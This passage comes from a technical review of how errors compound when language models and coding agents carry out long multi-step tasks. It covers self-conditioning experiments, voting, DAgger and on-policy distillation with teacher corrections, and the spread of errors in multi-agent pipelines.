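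Recovery changes the result even more. Suppose a language model goes wrong at 1% of steps but has a 20% chance of getting back on track at each step after that. By the same calculation as for the handwriting classifier, it is on track 95% of the time in a long run. LeCun's formula gives a 0.004% chance of success after 1,000 steps, which is correct if success means making no mistakes at all. Recovery helps when only the final result matters. Miranda suggests testing which model better fits systems that include a checker, such as a program that rejects invalid proof steps.

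Dependence between steps can also make matters worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model in which every earlier mistake adds a fixed amount, c, to the chance of another. If the error rate with a correct history is ε, the rate at step t is approximately

ε(1 + c)^(t−1)

With ε = 1% and c = 0.05, the error rate reaches 11% by step 50. The paper offers this as an intuition and does not fit it to data. Sinha and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way.

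### The running-sum experiment

Long tasks usually require planning, knowledge and careful execution. Sinha and colleagues removed the need for the first two. They gave the model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its value, add it to the running total and write only the new total.

They scored the answers in two ways. *Task accuracy* is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. *Turn accuracy* is the share of turns in which the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. If the true total is 57 but the model has written 60, and the next word is worth −31, then 29 counts as a correct turn. Turn accuracy therefore excludes the error that a wrong total passes on to every later one, as a wrong report did in the lamp example.

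The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task needed no extra knowledge. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up values or only added pairs of numbers, but their accuracy declined slowly when they kept a running total of numbers given directly.

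Qwen3-32B's own mistakes cannot explain why its task accuracy fell below 50%. Task accuracy counts a run as failed at the first mistake, and the history contains no mistakes before then. The model must have averaged less than about 95.5% accuracy per turn over the 15 turns with a correct history, since 0.955^15 is about one half. But turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, and either the growing length of the history or the mistakes in it could have caused that.

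### Planting mistakes in the history

To separate the effect of length from the effect of past mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers are correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn comes from length. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises comes from the mistakes, because the length stays the same.

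| Models | Turn-100 accuracy, no planted errors | As the planted error rate rises |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 and Gemma3, no thinking | Below first-turn accuracy, but better in larger models | Falls steadily |
| Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, no thinking | Nearly perfect | Still falls |
| Qwen3, with thinking | Stable | No clear change, even when every earlier answer is wrong |

Sinha and colleagues call the effect of a model's earlier mistakes on its later turns *self-conditioning*. Increasing model size largely solved the length problem over 100 turns but did not reduce self-conditioning.

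The DNA task in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* gives similar evidence from long answers. The correctness of the whole answer so far had roughly twice the effect of the correctness of the last ten items, so older mistakes can matter too.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed agent runs, meaning cases where the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake or misjudged its progress because of one. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. They caution that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective. A repeated mistake can also have another cause, such as a question the model could never answer.

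### Thinking before answering

The Qwen3 models in the last row had been trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons why this removed self-conditioning. One is that training that rewards correct answers may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the way it began. The other is that the system deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

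Thinking does not protect models from earlier mistakes in every task. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems together with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10% to 20%. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score from 51.9% to 17.5%, but GPT-5's only from 88.8% to 88.1%. On 13 problems from the 2025 competition, GPT-5's score fell from 87.5% to 81.7%.

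Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In a number puzzle where Cheng and colleagues could compare the structure of solutions, the new attempts still resembled the faulty one. The task may explain the contrast with the running sum. A model can work out the next update there without studying its old answers, but these models were told to read the faulty solution closely.

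### Self-checking, voting and a shorter history

Sinha and colleagues tried three other remedies. In one, they prompted the model to check its previous total before each update and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. It barely helped the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

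Majority voting, in which the model answers the same turn several times and keeps the most common answer, helped only slightly. For Gemma3 12B, it helped much less than using the same number of tokens for step-by-step reasoning. One likely reason is that every vote came from the same model reading the same history, so the votes could share a mistake.

A *sliding context window*, which keeps only the most recent turns, worked better. Gemma3 12B got through more turns with shorter windows. This method suits a running sum as long as the dictionary stays in the prompt, because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word's value. A ten-turn window would make it impossible to tell whether a word appeared 150 turns ago. The window also can't correct a wrong total, because it must keep the latest total for the next addition.

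### Voting on isolated steps

Voting can work much better when each model call includes only the information needed for one step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. Their system asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead, and discarded responses with warning signs such as formatting errors. It completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

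If there is only one plausible wrong answer and the votes are independent, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.99, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves correctly, and requiring a lead of four gives 99%. But if p is below one half, voting makes the result worse. At p = 0.4 with a required lead of three, the right answer wins only 23% of the time.

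Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. Most moves were easy, but on a few the models chose the wrong move more than half the time. This also breaks the assumption of a constant p, because an average over all moves hides the few that stop every run. Isolated calls could not recover either, since each one treated the position it received as correct.

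Their remedy restores a little context. When several answers for a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system chooses among the results by vote. Looking ahead can expose a mistake that a single move does not. This let o4-mini solve puzzles with 13 pieces on each side (195 moves), while fully isolated steps failed beyond 11 pieces on each side (143 moves).

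### How many steps models can manage

In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave the model all the words at once and searched for the longest list it could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. With reasoning, the 2025 results were:

| Model | Words added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
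| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

These figures are from models several generations old, and they measure one long answer rather than many turns. Because a list can be added without working through it in order, Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, and again found that reasoning helped greatly.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) tested another long task by having a model calculate MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. At 99% accuracy per call, the formula predicts success only 14% of the time. The researchers made the calculation reliable by having the model repeat basic operations and compare the answers.

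### A counter that fails without earlier mistakes

Turn accuracy combines everything a model must do in a turn. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored the parts separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, received 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and recognize any code it had seen before. Its earlier answers stayed in the conversation history.

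The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs, but errors in adding the two numbers did not clearly increase. Adding a list of the codes seen so far made duplicates easier to recognize but caused the counter to fail in every run. Added context can therefore cause errors in a value the model carries between turns, even if the history contains no mistakes.

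Serval also planted one mistake by adding 10 to the counter in the model's last answer. After 16 to 20 more steps, the counter was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. The single mistake did not visibly cause new ones. Each update was correct but started from a wrong number, so the error was inherited, and Sinha and colleagues' turn accuracy would have counted those updates as correct. When Serval instead stated the true count before every later record, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

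A further test combined the irrelevant text with different additions over 200 steps. There were 20 runs of each kind.

| Text before each record | Runs with a counter error | Answers with a wrong counter |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 15 | 37% |
| Irrelevant text and the true count | 0 | 0% |
| Irrelevant text and neutral words of the same length | 19 | 43% |
| Irrelevant text, with the true count once after the first error | 15 | 21% |

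After a single correction, some runs stayed right, some went wrong again and five never recovered. Repeating the true count was a better remedy here than shortening the history would be, because it replaces the wrong value. But it requires a separate program that can supply the right value. Such a program is trivial to write for a counter, but for many other tasks it would have to perform the task itself.

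These results do not contradict self-conditioning, since adding one is easier than looking up a value and adding it to a total. Serval also found that errors in recognizing duplicates became more common late in the run. This increase remained when the analysis stopped each run at its first mistake of any kind, although that left only five late errors on each of the two computers used. A rising error rate alone therefore does not establish self-conditioning. Planting mistakes while holding length constant gives much stronger evidence.

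### Unfamiliar input or an unreliable author

Self-conditioning could be ordinary input shift, like exposure bias, if histories full of mistakes are rare in the training data. The model could also have learned to follow mistakes with more mistakes, because it was trained to predict text, and text with several arithmetic mistakes probably comes from a careless author who will make more.

A small calculation shows how strong the inference could be. Suppose 95% of authors make mistakes in 1% of lines and the other 5% make them in 30%. After ten lines with one mistake, the best prediction is a 3% chance of a mistake in the next line. With two mistakes, it is 23%. A model that made these predictions would be predicting human text correctly, but its ability to add would not have changed.

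Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues describe this kind of error formally in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize, and an expert who knows which one always opens it. A model learns from recordings of the expert but is not given the prize's location. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the box the expert chose always held the prize. A model should learn from the results of its actions, but not treat its own choice of action as evidence about something it did not know.

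Missing information cannot be the whole explanation. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) found that models predicted the last digit of an answer less accurately after wrong earlier digits, although the last digit does not depend on them. That result fits both input shift and inference. Three tests could help tell them apart:

| Test | If the input is unfamiliar | If the model infers an unreliable author |
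|---|---|---|
| Write correct earlier totals in a strange format | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays the same |
| Attribute the wrong totals to an author who has since been replaced | Accuracy stays low | Accuracy recovers |
| Train on one kind of mistake and test on another | Little improvement | Clear improvement |

Existing studies come closest to the test of attribution. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and repeated it word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. The models then explicitly rejected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often in the main results. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar gap. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected mistakes reduced that gap by 76%, which would be expected if such corrections were rare in the original training data. But both studies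 measured whether models caught an existing mistake, not whether it led to new ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the wrong claim.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, measured later answers directly. In spatial reasoning problems, a wrong answer from the user lowered accuracy by 39% on average, and wrong answers presented as the model's own lowered it by 37%. If models were inferring their own reliability from earlier mistakes, their own mistakes should lower accuracy more than the user's. However, these were wrong answers to the same question, and models often copied them. In the running sum, each turn has a new answer, so copying is a less likely explanation. A cleaner test would change only the supposed author of the earlier totals.

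Larger models are better at predicting how a text will continue, and they self-condition no less than smaller ones, which slightly favors the inference explanation. The success of thinking models also fits this explanation, since reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. But those models may simply have ignored their earlier answers.

Retraining would not settle the question by itself. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) shows that training on the correct distribution also removes delusions like the one in the box example. Nam and colleagues found that the benefits of training with planted wrong answers carried over to other sets of multiple-choice questions. This training improved accuracy after wrong answers by 43% to 60% relative to the same reinforcement learning without planted answers. The gains did not reliably extend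 to repeated attempts in which the models made their own mistakes. Learning to disregard a wrong answer restores an ability the model already had, but does not help it with a question it could not already answer.

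## Software agents trained on their own trajectories with a teacher's corrections

Developers can let a model make its own mistakes and have a stronger model show it what to do next, instead of planting wrong answers in its history. Recent research does this mainly with coding agents, which fix bugs in existing software projects. In each turn, the agent writes some reasoning and a command, such as opening a file, changing a line or running tests. A program executes the command and returns the output. The complete record of these turns is a *trajectory*, or run.

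The agent's input at each turn is the whole run so far. Suppose it decides at turn 5 that a bug is in an unrelated file. By turn 20, its input may include the mistaken diagnosis, the text of several irrelevant files, an unnecessary edit and the error messages that edit caused. Recordings of a stronger model contain few such histories. Input shift therefore affects the agent's past reasoning and the tool results as well as the code.

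Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how this shift grows. They compared students with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert whose runs they had learned from, using 50 runs per model on a set of ten tasks. They used another model to convert the history at each turn into a list of numbers. The distance between the students' lists and the expert's dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, then rose more slowly. The expert's own runs stayed close to one another, so the length of the histories alone did not cause the increase. However, some of the distance may be harmless, since two agents can reach the same fix by different routes.

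### Who writes the history and who writes the target

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, describe four training methods with one formula. Each method adjusts the student π to increase the average of

w(s, a) · log π(a | s)

where s is the history, a is the action in the next turn and w is a weight. The methods differ in where these three come from.

| Method | Who produces the history | Who writes the action | Weight |
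|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teacher | Teacher | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Student | How much better the run scored than expected |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student | log(teacher's probability / student's probability) |
| DAgger | Student and teacher | Teacher | 1 |

Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's runs is behavior cloning. Reinforcement learning uses the student's own histories but usually gives each run a single score, such as whether the tests passed. That score does not indicate which of perhaps 50 turns went wrong.

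In *on-policy distillation*, the teacher assigns a probability to each token in the student's run. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the token's weight is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. Every token gets feedback, but *UOPD* (2026) points out that lowering the probability of a poor action does not directly supply a better one.

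With DAgger, the teacher writes the whole next action. If the student has opened the wrong file, the target might be a search for the function named in the error message. This target fits what the student has already done, whereas scheduled sampling keeps the original next word as the target even after the preceding text has changed. DAgger also needs only the teacher's text, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable.

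### DAgger for coding agents

Li, Qiang and colleagues trained two students from the Qwen3 family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family. They collected runs as follows:

1. At each turn, have the teacher write the next action, and record it as the target.
2. With probability β, execute the teacher's action. Otherwise, have the student write an action from the same history and execute that one.
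3. Add the executed action and its result to the history, and continue for up to 100 turns.
4. Discard the run if it does not end with a valid patch, meaning a set of code changes.
5. Train the student to produce the teacher's action at every turn, including turns where the student acted.

The procedure ran for five rounds of 512 tasks each. β was 1 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the last three. In another version, the student worked alone for up to 40 turns and the teacher finished the run. The teacher again provided a target for every turn.

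The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. An agent resolves an issue if its patch passes the project's tests. Li, Qiang and colleagues could run 466 of the issues.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
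| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger resolved about 18 more issues than distillation with the smaller student and about 17 more with the larger one. With 466 issues, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so chance could account for some of the difference. But DAgger came first at both sizes. It also came first on 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, resolving 17 with the smaller student and 19 with the larger, while distillation resolved 16 with each.

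The other comparisons are less evenly matched. The supervised baseline learned from 684 teacher runs that had passed the tests, while DAgger started from 2,560 runs and kept every one with a valid patch. Reinforcement learning used only 293 tasks. In a separate comparison with matched amounts of training data, DAgger reached 26% on 100 of the SWE-bench issues, while supervised fine-tuning peaked at 20%, so more data does not seem to explain all of DAgger's advantage over supervised training. Distillation and DAgger shared the same training settings but differed in both the histories and the targets, so it is impossible to tell from their scores which difference mattered more.

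Li, Qiang and colleagues also measured how far the 4B student's token probabilities were from the teacher's when the student worked alone. With supervised fine-tuning, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With both versions that used mixed runs, it stayed near 0.10. Input shift could explain the rise if the student drifted into histories missing from its training data, but so could overfitting to a small set of teacher runs. Measuring the divergence on new histories written by the teacher would help separate the two, because overfitting should raise it there as well.

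### Which failures became less common

A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the failed runs by their main cause. Li, Qiang and colleagues report each cause as a share of the failed runs. The table shows these figures converted to shares of all 466 issues for the 4B student.

| Outcome | Supervised | Distillation | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 22.9% | 23.4% | 27.3% |
| Patch with the wrong solution | 41.7% | 47.5% | 45.5% |
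| Patch to the wrong file | 17.8% | 14.3% | 13.9% |
| Patch with a syntax or runtime error | 15.2% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| No patch | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.1% |

Agents trained with DAgger edited the wrong file and wrote code that would not run less often than agents trained with supervised fine-tuning, but wrong solutions were no less common. One explanation is that corrections teach the student to notice and repair a bad step, while finding the right fix depends more on its underlying ability.

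Li, Qiang and colleagues emphasize that, among runs that ended without a patch, the student got stuck in repetitive loops in 44.3% with distillation and 22.7% with DAgger. But only about seven distillation runs and ten DAgger runs ended without a patch, so the comparison is roughly three runs against two. They also conclude that limited context length is the main remaining obstacle, because 57.5% of DAgger's runs without a patch ran out of context. That is about six runs, whereas more than 200 ended with a wrong solution.

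### Differences from the original algorithm

The method keeps DAgger's central idea, which is that the teacher labels every state a run reaches, whether the agent or the teacher was in control. It differs in other ways from the algorithm that Ross and colleagues analyzed.

Li, Qiang and colleagues updated the student on a fresh batch in each round instead of retraining on the data from all rounds. The student's weights carried over between rounds, but nothing ensured that it still did well on earlier histories. The method therefore lacked the data aggregation that gives DAgger its name and that the no-regret argument relies on.

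The teacher's share of executed turns also stayed high, averaging 0.72 over the five rounds instead of approaching zero. Even in the last three rounds, the student wrote only 40% of the turns, so it wrote five in a row about 1% of the time. Once deployed, it writes every turn. The training data covered histories with occasional student mistakes much better than histories in which the student had been lost for 20 turns, and discarding runs without a patch removed more of these long failures.

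The version in which the teacher finishes the run scored lower, even though it contains long stretches of uninterrupted student work, so more realistic histories evidently did not guarantee a better student. This may be because the teacher's long endings added many turns that resembled ordinary teacher runs, or because the teacher's advice was less useful after many mistakes in a row. The results support mixing in the teacher's turns as a practical method, but DAgger's guarantee does not apply to it.

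### An expert that takes over partway

Lauffer and colleagues had already tested a simpler method, which they call *on-policy expert corrections*. The student starts the task, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 the expert takes over and finishes it. The program reformats the history to suit the expert, without indicating that another model wrote it. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The expert then found the bug and wrote and tested a patch.

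They kept a run only if its patch passed the tests, and trained the student on the expert's turns. Such filtering is difficult with ordinary DAgger because many of the expert's actions serve only as training targets and are never executed, so tests can't show whether they would have worked. But filtering also removes every mistake that the expert failed to repair, so the student learns only from situations where recovery was fairly likely.

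The larger student had 32 billion parameters and had already trained on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also served as the expert. The table gives its scores on SWE-bench Verified after further training.

| Additional training runs | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 expert runs and 961 takeovers | 39.0% |
| 2,000 expert runs and 961 takeovers | 40.0% |

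The second and fourth rows use almost the same number of runs, so the gain of four points, or 20 issues, came from replacing about a third of the expert's runs with takeovers. Training on a mixture worked better than training on either kind alone. The expert's complete runs show how to start a task, which takeovers often leave to the student.

Lauffer and colleagues found that later takeovers helped more, but the evidence is weak. Scores were 31.0% for takeovers at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30, a range of eight issues out of 500. They also note that the method lacks DAgger's guarantee. Only the expert's first turn follows a history written entirely by the student. After ten more turns, the expert has written the most recent part of the history.

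### Which turns to learn from

A takeover run contains a mistake and its repair, so a student trained on every turn also learns to repeat the mistake. Lauffer and colleagues therefore *masked* the student's turns, leaving them in the input but excluding them from the loss. They also removed runs with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. The table shows the results without each precaution. SWE-bench Lite is a different selection of issues.

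| Training on takeovers | 32B student, Verified | 7B student, Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 13.3% |
| Both precautions | 40.0% | 17% |
| No masking | 31.8% | 17% |
| No repetition filter | 36.4% | 11% |

Training the larger student on its own turns as well as the expert's erased nearly all the benefit of the expert's turns. For the smaller student, masking its own turns made no difference, and the study does not establish why. Training on repetitive runs was harmful even though those runs had passed the tests. Some tasks were easy enough for an agent to solve despite getting stuck in a loop, so passing the tests did not mean that every turn was worth copying.

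Robotics researchers face a similar choice about whether to train on mistakes as well as corrections. In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to fold a towel. Trained only on successful demonstrations, it succeeded 40% of the time. Adding complete recordings of failures and recoveries reduced this to 0%, while adding only the recoveries left it at 40%. They argue that a policy trained on the complete recordings can learn to treat the mistake as a necessary step before the correction.

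Cutting out the mistake was possible because the robot acts on its current observation alone. A coding agent reads its whole history, so cutting out the student's turns would remove the unfamiliar input the training was meant to cover. Masking the student's turns keeps that input without training the student to imitate it. DAgger does not need masking for this purpose, because every student turn already has a teacher's action as its target.

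Liufu and colleagues also tried keeping all the data and labeling each part of a recording by how useful it was. With four times as much recovery data, the robot succeeded 70% of the time with these labels and 20% without them. These towel results come from few trials, but the differences are large.

### Distillation with a stronger student

The distillation results above came from students that initially resolved about a tenth of the issues. In *SWE-OPD*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with a much better student, Qwen3.5-9B, and used Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher. They tested two versions of distillation on 5,000 training tasks. One uses the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote, and the other compares the two models on the student's most likely candidates for each token. SWE-bench Pro and Multilingual are further sets of coding tasks, and each score is an average over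 four runs.

| Training | Verified | Pro | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 35.9% | 43.0% |
| Supervised, on unfiltered teacher runs | 54.8% | 34.5% | 40.5% |
| Distillation, written token | 61.7% | 37.9% | 45.2% |
| Distillation, likely candidates | 60.5% | 39.4% | 45.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning made this student worse, although it had doubled the 4B student's score in the DAgger study. One difference is that He, Chen and colleagues kept the teacher's failed runs, to match how they treated the student's runs. They expect that training only on the teacher's successful runs would recover part of the loss. The starting point probably matters too, because a student that can already complete a task has less to gain from training on a teacher's runs. Before training, the 4B student submitted a patch for only 52% of issues, and supervised fine-tuning raised this to 98%.

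The student's histories did not need constant updating. In one version, He, Chen and colleagues collected runs from the original student once, stored the teacher's scores and then trained on them. This still improved on the untrained students and reduced computing time by 59% in one experiment and 73% in another. Because the histories came from the student before training, they matched its behavior less closely as training went on. The improvement suggests that this mismatch was still fairly small by the end of training.

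A falling training loss did not always mean a better agent. When He, Chen and colleagues trained another student, from the GLM family, by comparing a list of likely candidate tokens, it began to repeat itself severely while the loss kept falling. They identified a possible cause: the loss covered only the tokens on the list, but one part of the training signal could push probability toward tokens outside it, so the loss would not reflect the damage. Training on the written token alone remained stable in their test.

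### Cold starts

On-policy data are less useful when the student can do almost nothing. Its early runs soon reach a dead end, so the teacher ends up correcting histories that a competent student would never produce. Researchers call this the *cold-start* problem. In the DAgger study, distillation reached 13% on the 100-issue test after about 3,000 training samples, compared with 20% for DAgger, which began with the teacher in full control.

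*Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) uses a remedy from an earlier method. Training replays most of a successful run and lets the student complete only the last few turns. The student takes over at progressively earlier turns as training continues, so it first practices near the goal, where even a weak student has a chance of finishing.

A cold start may also explain why DAgger did not help in one case. Chandok and Park (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation*, trained a model to label scientific images by clicking in a graphical interface. The model failed completely on two of nine artificial tasks when working alone. One required marking the head and tail of several animals over ten video frames, and the other required marking body parts.

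For each task, they collected 50 runs in which the model made 90% of the clicks and a program that knew the correct answers made the rest. They repeated these data 50 times, mixed them with the original training data and trained the model further. Success on both tasks stayed at 0%. In 60 test runs, the model never placed a marker before reaching the 500-step limit.

Chandok and Park conclude that the model failed because the tasks were fundamentally difficult for it, not because input shift caused errors to compound. Some evidence supports this conclusion. The original training data included simulated mistakes followed by corrections, so the model had seen some ways to recover. Also, a run without any markers cannot have failed because badly placed markers accumulated.

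But the model could do part of the body-part task when given a correct history. On turns that called for a marker, it then clicked within five pixels of the right place 37.1% of the time. Working alone, it placed no markers. Input shift could explain this gap if a few wrong early clicks led to screens the model had rarely seen in training. The gap does not prove this either, because the 37.1% does not measure whether the model would have chosen to place a marker at all.

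The experiment was also a weak test of DAgger because it used a single round of data collection, with the model in control for most of it. If the model behaved then as it did in the final test, most of the new data showed screens with few or no markers. Placing the first marker can take three correct clicks: choosing an animal, choosing head or tail, and clicking on the image. The program would make three particular clicks in a row only once in 1,000 attempts. Repeating the same 50 runs could not add the missing later screens.

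Other limits could have caused failure even without input shift. The model could see only its last 20 screens, although a complete run took between 200 and 660 actions, and some runs needed more than the 500 steps allowed. However, Gemini 3 Flash completed the head-and-tail task 53.1% of the time when given a written description of the current state.

A more informative experiment would start the model from different points in a correct run. If the model continued correctly for a while and then failed, its own history would be the likely problem. If it failed immediately from every starting point, Chandok and Park's explanation would be more convincing. One small round of DAgger did not help, but the result does not show why.

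### Teachers on unfamiliar histories

All these methods assume that the teacher can give good corrections after the student has made mistakes. But a language-model teacher's output also depends on its input, and its training may have included few histories like the student's. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) therefore argues against trusting the teacher's signal equally at every turn.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, looked for this problem in text-based household, science and shopping tasks. They measured the teacher's perplexity on the student's words, which is how improbable the words were under the teacher model. Perplexity rose from turn to turn and fell only slightly between training steps 100 and 200. They interpret this as a sign that the teacher's guidance became less reliable.

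High perplexity alone is ambiguous, however, because a good teacher should assign a low probability to a foolish action, and that is correct feedback. A more direct test is whether the teacher can still complete the task from the student's history. In the takeover experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for 62.3% of a set of tasks, while the 32B student working alone succeeded in 36% of its attempts on them, so the expert was clearly still useful after the student's mistakes. Lauffer and colleagues do not report a success rate for new expert runs on the same tasks, so it is unclear how much those mistakes lowered the expert's success rate.

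Li, Zheng and colleagues addressed the problem by mixing student and teacher turns, much as the DAgger study did. The teacher's share of turns fell from 100% to zero over the first 80% of training, and for the rest the student trained entirely on its own histories. Training discouraged actions to which the teacher gave low probability on the student's turns, while on the teacher's turns it encouraged the student to give some probability to every action the teacher might take. Averaged over three students, the success rate was 25.5% higher in relative terms than with ordinary distillation. The smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained 32.8%.

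*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes the trade-off with an error bound that has two terms. One shrinks as the training histories become more like the student's own, and the other as they become more like the teacher's. Fully on-policy data are best when the teacher remains reliable, for example in short tasks or when the two models are similar. In long tasks with a much stronger teacher, histories between the student's and the teacher's can be better. This may be one reason the DAgger study got good results even though the teacher always wrote most of the turns.

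Other methods decide at each turn whether the teacher should step in. *UOPD* replaces a student's action with a correction depending on how uncertain the teacher is about that action, while *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) bases the decision on how much the two models disagree. Both depend on the teacher's probabilities, which may be misleading on an unfamiliar history.

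### The cost of a teacher

The DAgger study used five rounds of 512 runs with up to 100 turns each, so it could have needed as many as 256,000 teacher responses, more than any human programmer could reasonably supply. Distillation requires less teacher computation per run, because scoring a finished text takes less computation than writing a new one. With takeovers, the teacher writes only the turns after the switch, but failed runs use computation too. In the 32B experiment, takeovers succeeded only 12% of the time on a second set of harder tasks.

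A teacher does not have to be a larger model. Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Memento No More*, used the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model as both student and teacher, and gave the teacher hints written by people:

1. Run the student without hints, and have a person identify the kinds of mistakes it makes.
2. Write a short hint for each kind, along with a script or a prompt that finds the turns where the mistake occurs.
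3. Insert the hint at those turns, and have the model write a corrected action.
4. Train the model to give the same response without seeing the hint.

One hint can correct the same mistake in many runs, so people do not have to label each turn. The teacher has information that the student lacks. A similar gap caused trouble for the robot arm whose expert could see hidden objects, but here the information is mostly general advice about tools and procedures, which the student can learn and apply to new tasks. After three rounds of feedback, the trained model answered more questions correctly on a test of tool use than the untrained model did with task-specific hints in its prompt. The method can correct only mistakes that people notice and that the model can avoid once it has a hint. Mistakes that persist even with good hints require a more capable teacher.

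## Chains of language models that hand work to one another

Many applications split a task among several language-model calls. For example, one call searches for documents, another drafts a report from them, and others check and edit the draft. The calls may go to different models or to one model with different instructions. Developers call each stage an *agent* and the whole arrangement a *multi-agent system*. In most of these systems, nobody has trained any stage on the others' output. The developer writes a prompt for each role and relies on the model's general ability to read the input it receives.

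### Why multiplying stage accuracies misleads

Suppose one stage takes notes that are right 90% of the time, and a second stage writes a correct answer from correct notes 90% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 81%, but if the second stage also answers correctly from half of the wrong notes, the system is right 86% of the time. Multiplying therefore overstates the error in this case. It can also understate the error, because developers often measure a stage's accuracy on short, tidy test inputs. If the correct notes are long and badly organized in use, the second stage might succeed with only 75% of them. The system would then be right 72.5% of the time, including the answers it gets right from wrong notes.

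In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted, delayed or corrupted messages between agents to measure how often such systems recover. Of 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task. In 1,457 runs, the fault changed something later in the workflow but the system still completed the task. Among 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, and this share rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing. A shortened message still looks like a normal one, so the next agent works from less evidence.

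### The Hallucination Snowball

A later stage can also hide a mistake by changing its form. Singh and Pawar (2026) studied this in *The Hallucination Snowball*, using a pipeline of four agents that writes financial reports. A researcher copies figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for consistency. Each later agent reads only the previous agent's text, so only the researcher sees the filings.

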